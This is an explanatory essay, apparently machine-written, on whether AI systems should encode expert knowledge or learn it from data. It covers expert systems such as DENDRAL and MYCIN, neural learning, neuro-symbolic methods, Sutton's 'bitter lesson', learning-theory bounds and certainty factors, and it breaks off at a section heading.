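# Encoding expert knowledge in AI systems or learning it from data: the evidence for combining symbolic and neural methods

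## What it means to encode knowledge and to learn it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that diagnose disease, forecast the weather or play chess need knowledge of their field, and they can get it in two ways. People can encode it by hand as rules, features, equations, constraints or program code, or the system can learn it by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to fit data or the results of its own trials. Encoding was the dominant approach up to the 1980s. Learning gained ground from the 1990s, and most systems in use today rely heavily on it while keeping some encoded knowledge.

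Researchers disagree about how much the encoded part still matters. Some hold that learning alone cannot reach the level of a human expert, while Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that general methods that exploit computation outperform methods built on human knowledge in the long run. The dispute tends to conflate three claims that need separate evidence: that encoding is necessary for expert performance, that it saves data or computation, and that it makes a system easier to check. For example, a system might reach expert performance without any encoded knowledge, but adding some could still reduce the data or computation needed for training, or make the system easier to audit.

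### One task, solved three ways

Suppose a company wants a program that decides whether an incoming email is a fraud. An investigator who has seen a lot of them might write three rules:

1. If the sender's name is that of a bank, and the sending address does not belong to that bank, the email is an impersonation.
2. If the email requests a password or a payment, and sets a deadline of less than a day, the email applies pressure.
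3. If the email is an impersonation and applies pressure, it is a fraud.

All of the filter's knowledge about fraud is in those lines. Anyone can read them and work out why the filter flagged a given message. But a fraudster who gives his victims two days will get past the filter until somebody edits rule 2.

The learned version starts from examples. Somebody collects perhaps 20,000 old emails and labels each one as fraudulent or honest. A program turns every email into a list of numbers (how often certain words occur, whether a link's visible text differs from its real address), and a training procedure finds a weight for each number so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. The result is a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories. Nobody writes a rule about deadlines, but if they are more common in fraudulent mail, the weights on deadline words grow, and the two-day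 deadline probably counts as evidence of fraud too. The drawback is that coincidences in the examples also affect the weights. If most of the frauds in the collection happened to arrive on a Monday, and the day of the week is among the numbers, Monday becomes evidence of fraud.

A combined system can use each method for the part of the task that suits it. Pressure is easy to recognise but hard to define, so a trained classifier detects it. An address can be checked against a list of banks' addresses, so a written rule does that, and rule 3 combines the two results. If the classifier is a neural network, this is a small neuro-symbolic system, which combines a neural network with a symbolic component (a part that manipulates explicit symbols by stated rules).

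Factories face the same trade-off when they try to predict machine failures. Hamilton and Ali (2025), in *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)*, reviewed five years of that literature and found that learned models were generally more accurate than hand-written rules, which produced many false alarms and needed experts to keep tuning them. But the learned models needed large labelled data sets and performed poorly in new environments, and their answers were hard to explain.

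### How an expert system reaches a conclusion

The three fraud rules, plus a program to apply them, make a very small expert system. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, used the term for programs that solve problems by applying substantial knowledge of a specific area of expertise. The usual design separates the knowledge base, which holds the facts and rules, from the inference engine, a general program that draws conclusions from them. An engine that uses forward chaining starts with the facts. It finds that the address is false and records "impersonation", then finds the password request and the short deadline and records "pressure". Rule 3 now applies, so it records "fraud". An engine that uses backward chaining starts with the possible conclusion "fraud". Rule 3 shows what would establish it, so the engine looks for rules that could establish "impersonation" and "pressure",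 and works back until it reaches facts it can look up or request from the user.

PUFF, a program for diagnosing lung disease, is a realistically sized example of this design. It had 55 rules, one of which Feigenbaum (1977) printed in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*. If four conditions hold, including at least mild airway obstruction and a raised total lung capacity, that rule concludes with a strength of 0.9 that the obstruction is of the emphysema type. PUFF's builders took the inference engine from MYCIN, an earlier program for infectious diseases, and replaced MYCIN's medical rules with their own. They could do this only because the engine itself contained no medical knowledge.

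### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable parameters. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple curve. In a large network, the outputs of one layer of units become the inputs of the next. A single unit can illustrate how learning works. Let x₁ be 1 if an email contains a misleading link and 0 if not, and let x₂ be 1 if it contains a deadline and 0 if not. The unit computes s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and turns s into a probability of fraud, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A loss function measures how wrong the answer is. In this example, the loss is −log p for a fraudulent email and −log(1 − p) for an honest one, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it.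 Suppose all three parameters start at zero, so p = 0.5, and the first email is a fraud with both features present. The slope of the loss is −0.5 for each parameter. With a step size of 0.1, each parameter rises from 0 to 0.05, and p for that email rises from 0.50 to about 0.54. Training repeats this over all the emails many times. Large networks learn in much the same way, with billions of parameters.

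Even this unit's design limits what it can learn from emails. It can only add up weighted evidence, so a deadline must push the probability in the same direction in every email. The unit cannot represent a deadline as a sign of fraud when the link is misleading and a sign of honesty when it is not. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it favor some solutions over others before training. Choosing that bias is one of several ways people put knowledge into learning systems.

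### Where human knowledge enters

von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019), in *Informed Machine Learning*, sorted these ways by the stage they affect: the training data, the set of functions the model can represent, the learning algorithm, and the check on the finished model's output. The table divides the ground a little more finely. The last column matters most for the rest of the subject, since knowledge that data can override does a different job from knowledge that stays fixed.

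| Entry point | Example | Can data override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | "Impersonation and pressure mean fraud" | No, if the rules stay outside the network; yes, if they only set its starting weights |
| Input features | A yes/no value for a misleading link | Partly: training can ignore a feature, but cannot recover what the features leave out |
| Network architecture | A layout that treats a shape alike wherever it appears in a picture | No, for whatever the layout guarantees |
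| Loss function | A penalty for predictions that break a known law | Yes, when a better fit to the data outweighs the penalty |
| Physical equations | The equation of motion of a generator | Yes, as a penalty; no, when the model solves the equation itself |
| Training data | Experts' labels, simulated cases | Yes: other examples can outweigh them |
| Verifiers | A program that checks a proof by fixed rules | No |
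| Tools | A calculator or database that a model can call | The tool's working is fixed; the model can still misuse it or ignore the result |

The loss function is where the strength of a piece of knowledge becomes a number. In the formula that von Rueden and colleagues give, training minimises a sum of three terms:

λₗ × (error on labelled examples) + λᵣ × (penalty for complexity) + λₖ × (violation of known rules)

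The three λs are weights that the designer picks. The last term needs no labels. For example, water deeper in a lake must be at least as dense as the water above it, so a model of the lake can be penalized for breaking this rule even on days when nobody took a measurement. A larger λₖ increases the penalty for violations but never rules them out. Hevapathige and Seneviratne (2026) warn in *From Specification to Architecture* that a model trained with such a penalty (a soft constraint) may obey the rule on data like its training data but break it on other kinds of data. A hard constraint is built into the model's structure, so the model cannot break the rule.

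*Knowledge Integration in Differentiable Models* (Kang, Kim and Yun, 2026) compares encoding knowledge with learning it on a standard problem in power engineering, a single generator connected to a large grid. The angle δ of the generator's rotor follows the equation M·δ″ + D·δ′ + K·sin δ = P, where M is inertia, D is damping, K is the strength of the electrical coupling and P is the mechanical power going in. One model learned the motion from data, assuming only that it is continuous in time. Another was penalized during training for violating the equation. A third had the equation built in and learned only its unknown constants. The third model converged faster and more reliably than the penalized one, and controllers designed from it closely matched those designed from the true constants. However, the benchmark defines its generator by this same equation, so the model started with the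 correct form. Even the model without the equation gave controller settings within 0.36 percent of the correct ones. Adding the equation did not always help. The model without it extrapolated robustly, whereas the penalized model was accurate only over the time span it was trained on, because it had learned one particular solution rather than the law of motion.

Rules can also be soft. In knowledge-based artificial neural networks, a method from the 1990s that von Rueden and colleagues describe, the designer turns each condition of a rule into a connection with a positive or negative weight, adds extra units, changes all the weights slightly and then trains the network as usual. The network starts from the expert's rules, but training may move it away from them. Sometimes a model can learn the rules from data instead. The 2025 paper *Constraint-aware Learning of Probabilistic Sequential Models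 for Multi-Label Classification* studied data in which each item has several labels and certain combinations cannot occur, and found that its models could often learn these constraints from the examples. Learning a constraint does not guarantee that a model will always satisfy it, so the researchers built a separate variant that enforces the constraints.

Verifiers are the strictest way to add encoded knowledge to a neural system. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems, uses a neural network to propose steps and the proof checker Lean to accept or reject the result. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) observe in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* that an accepted proof is certain even though the network's reasons for choosing a step remain opaque. Tools provide less assurance. A calculator does not make arithmetic errors, but Chiatti and colleagues describe the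 way language models choose tools and use their output as "often brittle".

### Kautz's six classes

A list of entry points leaves open how the neural and symbolic parts of a system fit together. The usual vocabulary for that comes from the computer scientist Henry Kautz, who presented six classes at a conference in 2020:

1. An ordinary neural network with symbols going in and coming out, such as a translation program that takes English words and returns French ones.
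2. A symbolic program that calls a neural network for some decisions. In AlphaGo, the Go-playing system, a tree search explores possible moves and networks estimate which are promising.
3. A network and a symbolic program side by side, each with its own job. The network turns a photograph into a list of objects, and the program answers "how many red cubes are there?" from the list.
4. A network that absorbs symbolic knowledge through its training, for instance by learning to solve integrals from worked examples that an algebra program produced.
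5. A network with logical rules turned into a penalty in its loss function, as in Logic Tensor Networks.
6. A network that contains a full symbolic reasoner. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes this class as an ideal and reports Kautz's view that no existing system had reached it. A language model that calls a logic program comes near, except that the reasoning takes place outside the network.

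The borders between Kautz's classes are not firm. *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?* (2022) reports that Kautz originally presented classes 4 and 5 under one heading and separated them later. *Neurosymbolic AI* (2020) acknowledges that some researchers object to class 1 because it includes all of standard deep learning. The class numbers reflect how tightly the neural and symbolic parts are integrated, not how well the systems perform. AlphaGo, for example, is in class 2, though it beat the world's best Go players. Kautz has since worked on giving language models formal reasoning tools, which the University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning* page describes.

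### Tacit knowledge and the knowledge acquisition bottleneck

All encoding assumes that somebody can state the knowledge, but often the people who have it can't. A fraud investigator may sense that a message is wrong long before she can say why, and a rule she makes up afterwards may not be the one she used. Knowledge that people can use but can't put into words is called tacit knowledge. Feigenbaum, whose group at Stanford built several of the early expert systems, wrote of the expert, "He knows more than he is aware of knowing." In his experience, the best way to draw out this knowledge was for a second person, the knowledge engineer, to take the expert through many very specific cases. PUFF's engineers did this with 100 patients' records. They turned what the lung specialist told them into rules, ran the rules on further cases and went back to him with the wrong diagnoses. The gaps and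 contradictions in his own knowledge sometimes surprised or frustrated him.

This work is slow and expensive, a problem known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. PUFF took less than 50 hours of the specialist's time and under 20 person-weeks from the engineers, but it covered only one set of lung tests and its inference engine already existed. Interviews cannot help where there is nobody to interview, and the textbook chapter *Learning Linear Causal Models* notes that this is true of many tasks people would like to hand to machines. Newer forms of encoding have the same bottleneck. Hevapathige and Seneviratne complain that building a scientific theory into a network still requires a domain scientist and a machine learning engineer to work together by hand, and that the result does not carry over to the next problem.

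Learning removes the need to state a rule, because the investigator only has to label emails, which she can do by intuition. But examples can be as scarce as experts. Hamilton and Ali point to factory machines, which engineers usually repair before they break down, so complete records of a machine running to failure are rare and expensive.

### What "expert level" can mean

PUFF reached "expert level" in the most common sense, matching a specialist on a test. Its builders ran it on 150 cases that had not been used to write its rules and compared its diagnoses with an expert's. Agreement ranged from about 90 to 100 percent, depending on the disease and on whether severity had to match exactly or could differ by one degree. Testing on new cases was sound practice, but when an expert's answers are the standard, the expert's mistakes count as correct and a program loses marks for avoiding them.

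A blinded comparison avoids this. Independent specialists grade answers from the program and from human experts without knowing which are which. The program can then score higher than the humans, and the graders' opinion of computers cannot affect the marks. MYCIN's developers arranged such a comparison. The graders still see a written case, with the relevant facts already collected by someone who knew what to look for.

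Doing well in daily work is harder than doing well on test cases. Information arrives late or not at all, users ignore advice they don't trust, and the field changes after the program is finished. False alarms that look tolerable in a table of results can lead a maintenance crew to switch the system off. A program that matches specialists on every test case may still be useless on a hospital ward if entering the patient's data takes longer than making the diagnosis.

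## The argument that data alone is not enough, and the replies

Researchers usually present the arguments below as evidence that encoding expert knowledge is necessary for expert performance, but most of them better support the weaker claim that encoding reduces the number of examples or the computing time needed to reach a given score. A single system that reaches expert level without encoded knowledge of its field refutes the claim of necessity, at least for that field. A separate claim is that encoding makes it easier for a person to find a system's mistakes or guarantee limits on its behavior. A system with a worse score may well be easier to check in this way.

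### DENDRAL and the knowledge principle

Feigenbaum's version of the argument came out of a chemistry program. In 1965 he was looking for a scientific problem he could use to study how people form hypotheses, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg suggested working out a molecule's structure from its mass spectrum. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules up with a beam of electrons and sorts the fragments by mass. The chemist has to infer which structure would produce those fragments. Lederberg was involved in NASA's search for life on Mars (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, *DENDRAL*, 1993) and wanted to identify compounds that no library on Earth had catalogued.

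The program, DENDRAL, worked in three stages. A planner used patterns in the spectrum to list pieces that the molecule must or must not contain. A generator produced every arrangement of the atoms that fitted this list and the rules of chemical bonding, each exactly once. A tester then predicted each candidate's spectrum, compared it with the real one and ranked the candidates. The planner and the tester relied on rules that Stanford chemists had supplied in almost daily sessions with the programmers.

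For one molecule, with 20 carbon atoms, 45 hydrogens and a nitrogen, the rules about mass spectra left more than 1.25 million candidates. The team then added data from a nuclear magnetic resonance spectrometer and a simple theory for interpreting them, which left only the correct candidate. Feigenbaum reported dozens of similar results, but they don't isolate the effect of the added rules, because the program received a new measurement at the same time. Better evidence is that DENDRAL rivalled human experts only in the few families of molecules for which chemists had given it specialist rules. Within those families, it was usually faster and more accurate than the experts.

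Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum (1969), in *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference*, had already credited the program's power "in large measure" to its chemical knowledge. By 1977 Feigenbaum had generalized this into the principle that performance comes primarily from specialist knowledge and "only very secondarily" from the power of the reasoning method. He thought the same was true of people, and that a chess master, for example, was unlikely to be an expert algebraist as well.

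Feigenbaum's opponents hoped to find one powerful reasoning method for all problems, and DENDRAL was good evidence against their view. But the principle contrasts knowledge with reasoning, and leaves open whether the knowledge has to come from experts. Feigenbaum's group soon showed that it could come from data. Their program Meta-DENDRAL took molecules of known structure and their spectra, searched through possible fragmentation rules from the most general to the more specific, and kept the ones that the data supported. In some tests it recreated rule sets that experts had supplied earlier. It also found rules for a family of complex ringed molecules whose theory chemists had not finished working out, and experts judged those rules excellent. People still had to encode the format of the rules, but the program learned the rules themselves from examples.

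DENDRAL therefore supports the view that experts and programs need a lot of specific knowledge, which hardly anyone now disputes. The program usually processed only about 25 of a spectrum's 250 data points, because it used theory to propose structures and the spectrum mostly to verify them. Lindsay and colleagues, who include Feigenbaum, nevertheless think that DENDRAL's success at a time when general systems were failing did not settle which approach was better.

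### New combinations and rare cases

A different argument is that networks lack something that no number of examples can supply. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". Their explanation was that the mind combines symbols according to rules. A network that only associates inputs with outputs might learn one sentence and not the other.

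The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus tested the point in a 1998 experiment. He trained networks to copy binary numbers but showed them only even numbers, which end in 0. Given an odd number, the networks typically copied everything except the last digit, which they left at 0. People who see the same examples copy the whole number. The networks failed because gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so a weight attached to a digit that is always 0 never changes. Twenty years later, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. The networks also learned the command "jump" by itself, but then almost always failed at "jump twice".

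These failures were real, but they occurred in particular networks trained in particular ways. In 2023 Lake and Baroni trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on a long series of small artificial tasks that each required it to recombine words. It then combined new words about as systematically as people do. The researchers did not write the rule for combining words into the network, though they did choose tasks that would teach it. The argument is also narrower than its use in this debate suggests. It concerns general operations on symbols, such as "copy the input", and a system could have every such operation built in without containing any facts about medicine or chemistry.

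Rare cases are a stronger argument for using expert knowledge. If a disorder affects one patient in 10,000, a data set of 20,000 patients contains two of them on average, and about one in seven such data sets contains none. A physician can write a rule for the disorder after reading a single case report. But people can relieve this shortage of data by collecting the missing cases or simulating them, and for a language model, the case report is itself training data. Hand-written rules also cover only the rare cases that somebody thought of.

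### How much data knowledge can save

Learning theory puts a number on the saving. Suppose a learner chooses from a finite set H of candidate rules, or hypotheses, and picks any rule that fits all its training examples. Let ε be the error rate that the user will tolerate on new cases, and δ the risk the user will accept of ending up with a worse rule than that. Schapire and Mittal (2013), in the Princeton lecture notes *COS 511*, prove that m examples are enough if

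m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

A rule with an error rate above ε gets any one example right with probability below 1 − ε. It therefore fits m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such rules, so the probability that at least one of them fits all m examples is below |H|·e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

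If ε = δ = 0.05, the user wants 95 percent confidence in a rule that errs on at most 5 percent of new cases. If a rule consists of 100 yes/no choices, such as whether each of 100 features counts, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible rules. An expert who can settle 80 of the choices in advance reduces that to 2²⁰, about a million. Lecture slides from Czech Technical University's *Computational Learning Theory* treat prior knowledge this way, as a restriction on the set of concepts the learner considers.

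| | Candidate rules | ln\|H\| | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the expert | 2¹⁰⁰ | 69.3 | 1,447 |
| With the expert | 2²⁰ | 13.9 | 338 |

The expert has ruled out all but one in a trillion trillion of the candidates, and the number of examples that is sufficient has fallen by a factor of a little over four. That number grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so each choice the expert settles saves ln 2 / 0.05, or about 14 examples.

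The expert's help reduces the number of examples needed by 1,109, but a learner without the expert can still get the same guarantee from 1,447 examples, and a good learner may need fewer. The formula also ignores computation. No computer can try 2¹⁰⁰ rules one at a time, whereas a million is easy, so for a learner that tries every rule, the expert's help with the search matters more than the reduction in examples. Practical methods such as gradient descent avoid trying every rule, which narrows that gap as well. The guarantee also covers only the average error, so a rule that is wrong about every patient with a rare disorder can still be right 95 percent of the time.

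All of this assumes that the expert is correct. If she gets one of the 80 choices wrong, the true rule is no longer among the candidates, and no amount of data can restore it. Lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College list as a limitation of the bound that there may be no rule in the set that fits. If every remaining rule errs on more than 5 percent of cases, the chance that any of them fits 338 examples is below 5 percent, so a training procedure that accepts only a perfect fit will usually find no rule, which warns of the mistake. Most training procedures instead return the best rule they can find, and the mistake stays hidden until somebody tests that rule on fresh cases. An expert who is unsure of her knowledge does better to encode it as a penalty on rules that contradict it, because enough data can outweigh a penalty.

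Measured savings in training data can be larger than in this example. Jiayuan Mao, an AI researcher, built a system in which a neural network recognises the objects in a scene and a symbolic program answers questions about them, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. According to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025), she says that a purely neural system needs 700,000 examples to reach 99 percent accuracy on this task, while hers needs a tenth as many and reaches 92 percent with a hundredth as many. The saving is large, but the purely neural system also reaches 99 percent when it has enough examples.

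### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning from the results of trials), thinks that such savings mislead researchers. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, starts from the falling cost of computation. Researchers usually plan as if the computing power available to them were fixed, and on that assumption human knowledge is one of the only ways to improve a system. Over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, however, far more computing power becomes available. He then describes a pattern in four steps:

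1. Researchers try to build their knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and it is satisfying to do.
3. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even hold it back.
4. The breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that applies more computation through search and learning.

Sutton's cases are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In 1997 a chess computer beat the world champion with massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. About 20 years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from self-play. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton concludes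 that researchers should build in only "meta-methods" that can discover the complexity of the world, not what people have already discovered.

The essay rejects the claim that encoding is necessary. It concedes that encoding saves effort in the short term, and it does not discuss whether encoding makes systems easier to check. The third step of its argument, that built-in knowledge holds progress back, is the weakest. Sutton gives three reasons for it: built-in knowledge takes up researchers' time, they become psychologically committed to it, and it complicates a system in ways that make general methods harder to apply. All three are plausible, but none has to apply in a given case, and he says himself that the two approaches "need not run counter to each other". His cases also come from areas where data is easy to obtain. A computer can play itself at chess or Go as often as anyone likes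 (AlphaZero later learned chess by self-play from the rules alone), and recordings and photographs are plentiful. Data on a rare disease is limited by the number of patients, which more computation does not increase.

In 2025, Sutton told *Nature* that the lesson still applied and that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake."

### Brooks's reply

Six days after Sutton's essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) published a rebuttal, *A Better Lesson*. He argues that the human contribution had moved elsewhere rather than disappeared. The networks that had come to dominate image labelling were convolutional, meaning that people had designed them to treat an object alike wherever it appears in the picture. Brooks considers this central to the design, although Sutton mentions it only as a minor leftover. Making a network learn it from examples, Brooks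 argues, would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude.

Brooks also thinks these networks have too little knowledge built in. One of them mistook a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake because they know that stop signs are red and can see the red in any light. If engineers fix the problem by assembling a huge training set with the right labels, they have encoded the knowledge in the labels, which Brooks calls "sleight of hand". His other points are about the resources these networks need, including large data sets, electricity, and the special hardware that engineers were designing because chips were improving more slowly. He wants everything that goes into a solution to be counted, including all the human ingenuity.

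It is fair to count choosing a network layout or labelling a photograph as building in knowledge, and doing so makes Sutton's contrast less sharp. But it doesn't show that expert knowledge is necessary. By that standard every system contains built-in knowledge, so the claim is true by definition, and labelling a stop sign requires no expert. Convolution has not proved indispensable either. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes how vision, language and other fields have been converging on the transformer, which has much less knowledge of images built into it than a convolutional network.

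### Belle and Marcus, and LeCun's objection

The current case for combining the two approaches is broader than Feigenbaum's or Fodor and Pylyshyn's. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) list six limitations of purely neural models and call neuro-symbolic AI "likely necessary for progress", though not sufficient. They argue mainly that reliable answers about objects in the world require a world model, an explicit representation of what exists and how it behaves, and that neuro-symbolic methods can provide one.

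Two of the six limitations, weak step-by-step reasoning and poor performance when conditions change, could support the claim of necessity. Belle and Marcus's evidence on reasoning consists largely of studies in which language models failed at planning or at carrying out long procedures. The latest studies date from 2025, and newer models are far better at such work, so the studies are poor evidence that the limitation is "perhaps fundamentally irreparable", as Belle and Marcus put it. As they say, almost all statistical models do worse when conditions change, but so do hand-written rules, such as the fraud filter's rule about deadlines.

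Critics also complain that networks need a lot of data and do not easily take in expert knowledge missing from the data. These arguments about data efficiency are good ones wherever data are scarce.

Belle and Marcus's argument is strongest on the remaining limitations, opacity and the lack of guarantees, which both concern checking. A network assigns probabilities to possible answers, so an answer that breaks a safety rule can keep some small probability however long the training lasts. A separate program that rejects such answers removes that possibility, provided that someone has stated the rule correctly. Neither more data nor Sutton's history of chess and speech weakens this argument. Belle and Marcus acknowledge that a soft constraint does not guarantee that a rule will be followed, and add that networks sometimes learn properties other than the ones their designers intended.

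They also define neuro-symbolic very broadly. They include a language model that calls a code interpreter, and they treat AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as similar in spirit because its design includes geometric constraints. A code interpreter manipulates symbols by fixed rules but contains no knowledge of medicine or law. Even if every good system needed one, experts would not necessarily have to write down what they know. The survey that Scientific American describes has a similar limitation. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members whether neural networks alone would be enough to match human intelligence. The vast majority said no, and most thought that a large amount of symbolic AI would be needed. Their answers are evidence of opinion in the field, but the question was not about expert knowledge.

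Yann LeCun, a founder of deep learning and at the time Meta's chief AI scientist, objects from the other side. Scientific American quotes him as calling neuro-symbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning. His claim has some technical basis. Gradient descent depends on how the loss changes when a parameter moves slightly. A logical rule returns true or false, so a slight movement usually changes nothing, the slope is zero, and training has no direction to follow. This is a serious difficulty for designs that put logic inside the network. Logic Tensor Networks deal with it by letting a statement be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. The difficulty is much less serious for systems that keep the symbolic program outside the network and never train through it, as when a language model calls a calculator.

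### From "some bias" to "expert knowledge"

One argument for encoding knowledge rests on the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that a learner with no inductive bias cannot learn. Suppose emails are labeled fraudulent or honest and have three yes/no features, making eight kinds of email. A learner has seen the correct labels for seven of them. Of the 256 ways to label all eight, two agree with the known labels, and they differ on the eighth kind. If all 256 labelings are equally likely, no learner can do better than chance on the eighth. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the general result. With k possible labels and all labelings equally likely, every algorithm has an expected error of (k − 1)/k on unseen cases, whatever the training data. Lattimore and Hutter note that people often cite the theorems to argue that algorithms need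 knowledge of a specific domain.

The problem is the theorem's assumption that all labelings are equally likely. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, a thousand years of blue skies would then give no reason to expect blue rather than green tomorrow. Experience would be useless, and so would expert knowledge, which comes from experience. The theorem therefore applies to an expert's rules as much as to a learner's, and gives no reason to prefer the expert's.

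A learner needs a bias that suits the problems it will actually meet, but that bias may be very general. Lattimore and Hutter propose a preference for simplicity, measured by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the data. A short program can print a million 1s, but almost certainly no short program can reproduce the results of a million coin tosses. They prove that if problems that are simple in this sense are more likely, some algorithm does better than chance. They call this result "extremely weak", and nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly.

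Goldblum and colleagues looked for the same preference in real networks. They rearranged tables of data on advertising clicks and airline delays into images and gave them to convolutional networks designed for photographs. The tables had no spatial structure, yet the networks generalized, and the researchers proved error bounds that explained most of the networks' performance. The language model GPT-3 favored simple number sequences over complex ones, and so did untrained language models with random weights.

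The sample bound leads to the same conclusion. Fewer than 2²⁰ rules can be written in under 20 bits, so a version of the bound in University of Washington course notes shows that 338 examples are again enough for a learner that finds a rule this short that fits them. If the true rule is short, a learner that simply prefers short rules needs no more examples than one with an expert's help.

Whether a rule is short depends on the language it is written in, and somebody has to choose that language. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, argue that many standard algorithms are best understood as taking a model, and with it a bias, as input each time someone uses them, and that their guarantees hold only relative to that model. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) adds that no model has an absolute justification, because each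 does badly in some situations. So the no-free-lunch theorems do establish that some bias has to come from outside the training data.

The conclusion that experts must write their knowledge in depends on three further claims. The first is that the bias must be specific to the field, but Goldblum and colleagues give good evidence that a general one often works. The second is that the bias must come from a person. But a learner can acquire one from other data, as Lake and Baroni's transformer did from its practice tasks, or a program can try many learners and keep the one that does best on held-out examples, which Goldblum and colleagues found to carry only a small penalty. The third is that no obtainable amount of data could do the expert's job, which is sometimes true. A hospital with 400 records of a disease has enough for the guarantee in the worked example if an expert settles her 80 choices,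 and too few if she doesn't. Needing fewer records may decide whether the project is possible for that hospital. If it could pool its records with those of three hospitals of the same size, it would have 1,600, and the guarantee would hold without her.

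## Medical diagnosis: from MYCIN to language models

Encoding expert knowledge should work well in medicine, because there is little data on rare diseases but specialists can often describe their signs. Researchers have been writing such knowledge into programs since the early 1970s, when Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues at Stanford began work on MYCIN. The program identified the bacteria causing severe infections and recommended antibiotics.

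### How MYCIN reasoned

MYCIN had about 600 rules. One of them, in plain English, is: if a blood culture from a patient with serious burns contains a rod-shaped, gram-negative organism (one that does not hold the violet dye in a standard laboratory stain), then there is weak evidence, with a strength of 0.4, that the organism is *Pseudomonas*.

The program used backward chaining, starting from a hypothesis such as *Pseudomonas*. When it needed a fact that no rule could supply, such as where the culture came from, it printed a question. The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* records a session with the June 1978 version, in which the physician types the answers at a terminal and can mark an answer as uncertain. Physicians could also ask why a question was needed, and MYCIN would print the rule it was working on. A physician who disagreed with the advice could therefore find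 the rule responsible for it.

### Certainty factors

The 0.4 in the *Pseudomonas* rule is a certainty factor. University of Texas at Austin's *Certainty Factor Meaning* defines it as a measure of belief minus a measure of disbelief, on a scale from −1 (definitely false) through 0 (no information) to +1 (definitely true). If the physician is only half sure that the organism is rod-shaped, the rule contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. When two rules support the same conclusion, the second removes a share of the doubt that the first left. Suppose one rule supports *Pseudomonas* with a strength of 0.6 and another with a strength of 0.4:

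0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.76

Taking the rules in the other order gives the same total, and no number of supporting rules can push it above 1.

A certainty factor looks like a probability, but it describes how far the evidence should shift a belief and leaves out how likely the hypothesis was to begin with. If the probability of *Pseudomonas* is 0.4, the probability that it is some other organism must be 0.6, whereas an expert who gave a rule a strength of 0.4 meant only that the findings were some evidence for *Pseudomonas*.

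*Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (Heckerman, 1985) showed that the original definition of certainty factors contradicted MYCIN's own method of combining them. It proposed treating certainty factors as likelihood ratios on a different scale. The likelihood ratio λ is how many times more often a finding occurs when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. For supporting evidence, one scale that works is CF = 1 − 1/λ, so a certainty factor of 0.6 corresponds to λ = 2.5, and 0.4 to λ = 1.67. In probability theory, the ratios of independent findings multiply, which gives 4.17 here. Converting this back gives a certainty factor of 1 − 1/4.17 = 0.76, the same as MYCIN's total.

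To turn that ratio into a probability, a doctor also needs to know how common the organism is. The two findings raise the probability to 81 percent if half of all such infections are *Pseudomonas*, but only to about 4 percent if one in 100 is. The certainty factor is 0.76 in both cases.

Multiplying the ratios is also valid only if the findings are independent given the true diagnosis. If the second finding always accompanies the first, it adds no information and the total should stay at 0.6. Heckerman considered the model's assumptions "rarely true in practical applications". MYCIN's developers had avoided probability for practical reasons, which Heckerman's *The Certainty Factor Model* describes as common among AI researchers at the time. Fully describing the probabilities of 20 yes/no findings takes more than a million numbers for each disease. The usual shortcut was to assume independence,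 which the developers thought unrealistic, but certainty factors relied on a similar, less visible assumption. Heckerman and Shortliffe, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, later recommended belief networks, which use ordinary probabilities and record explicitly which findings depend on which.

The flaw seems to have done little harm to MYCIN's advice. When MYCIN's developers altered the certainty factors of individual rules, performance hardly changed, so the medical content of the rules probably mattered more than the arithmetic.

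### The blinded evaluation of 1979

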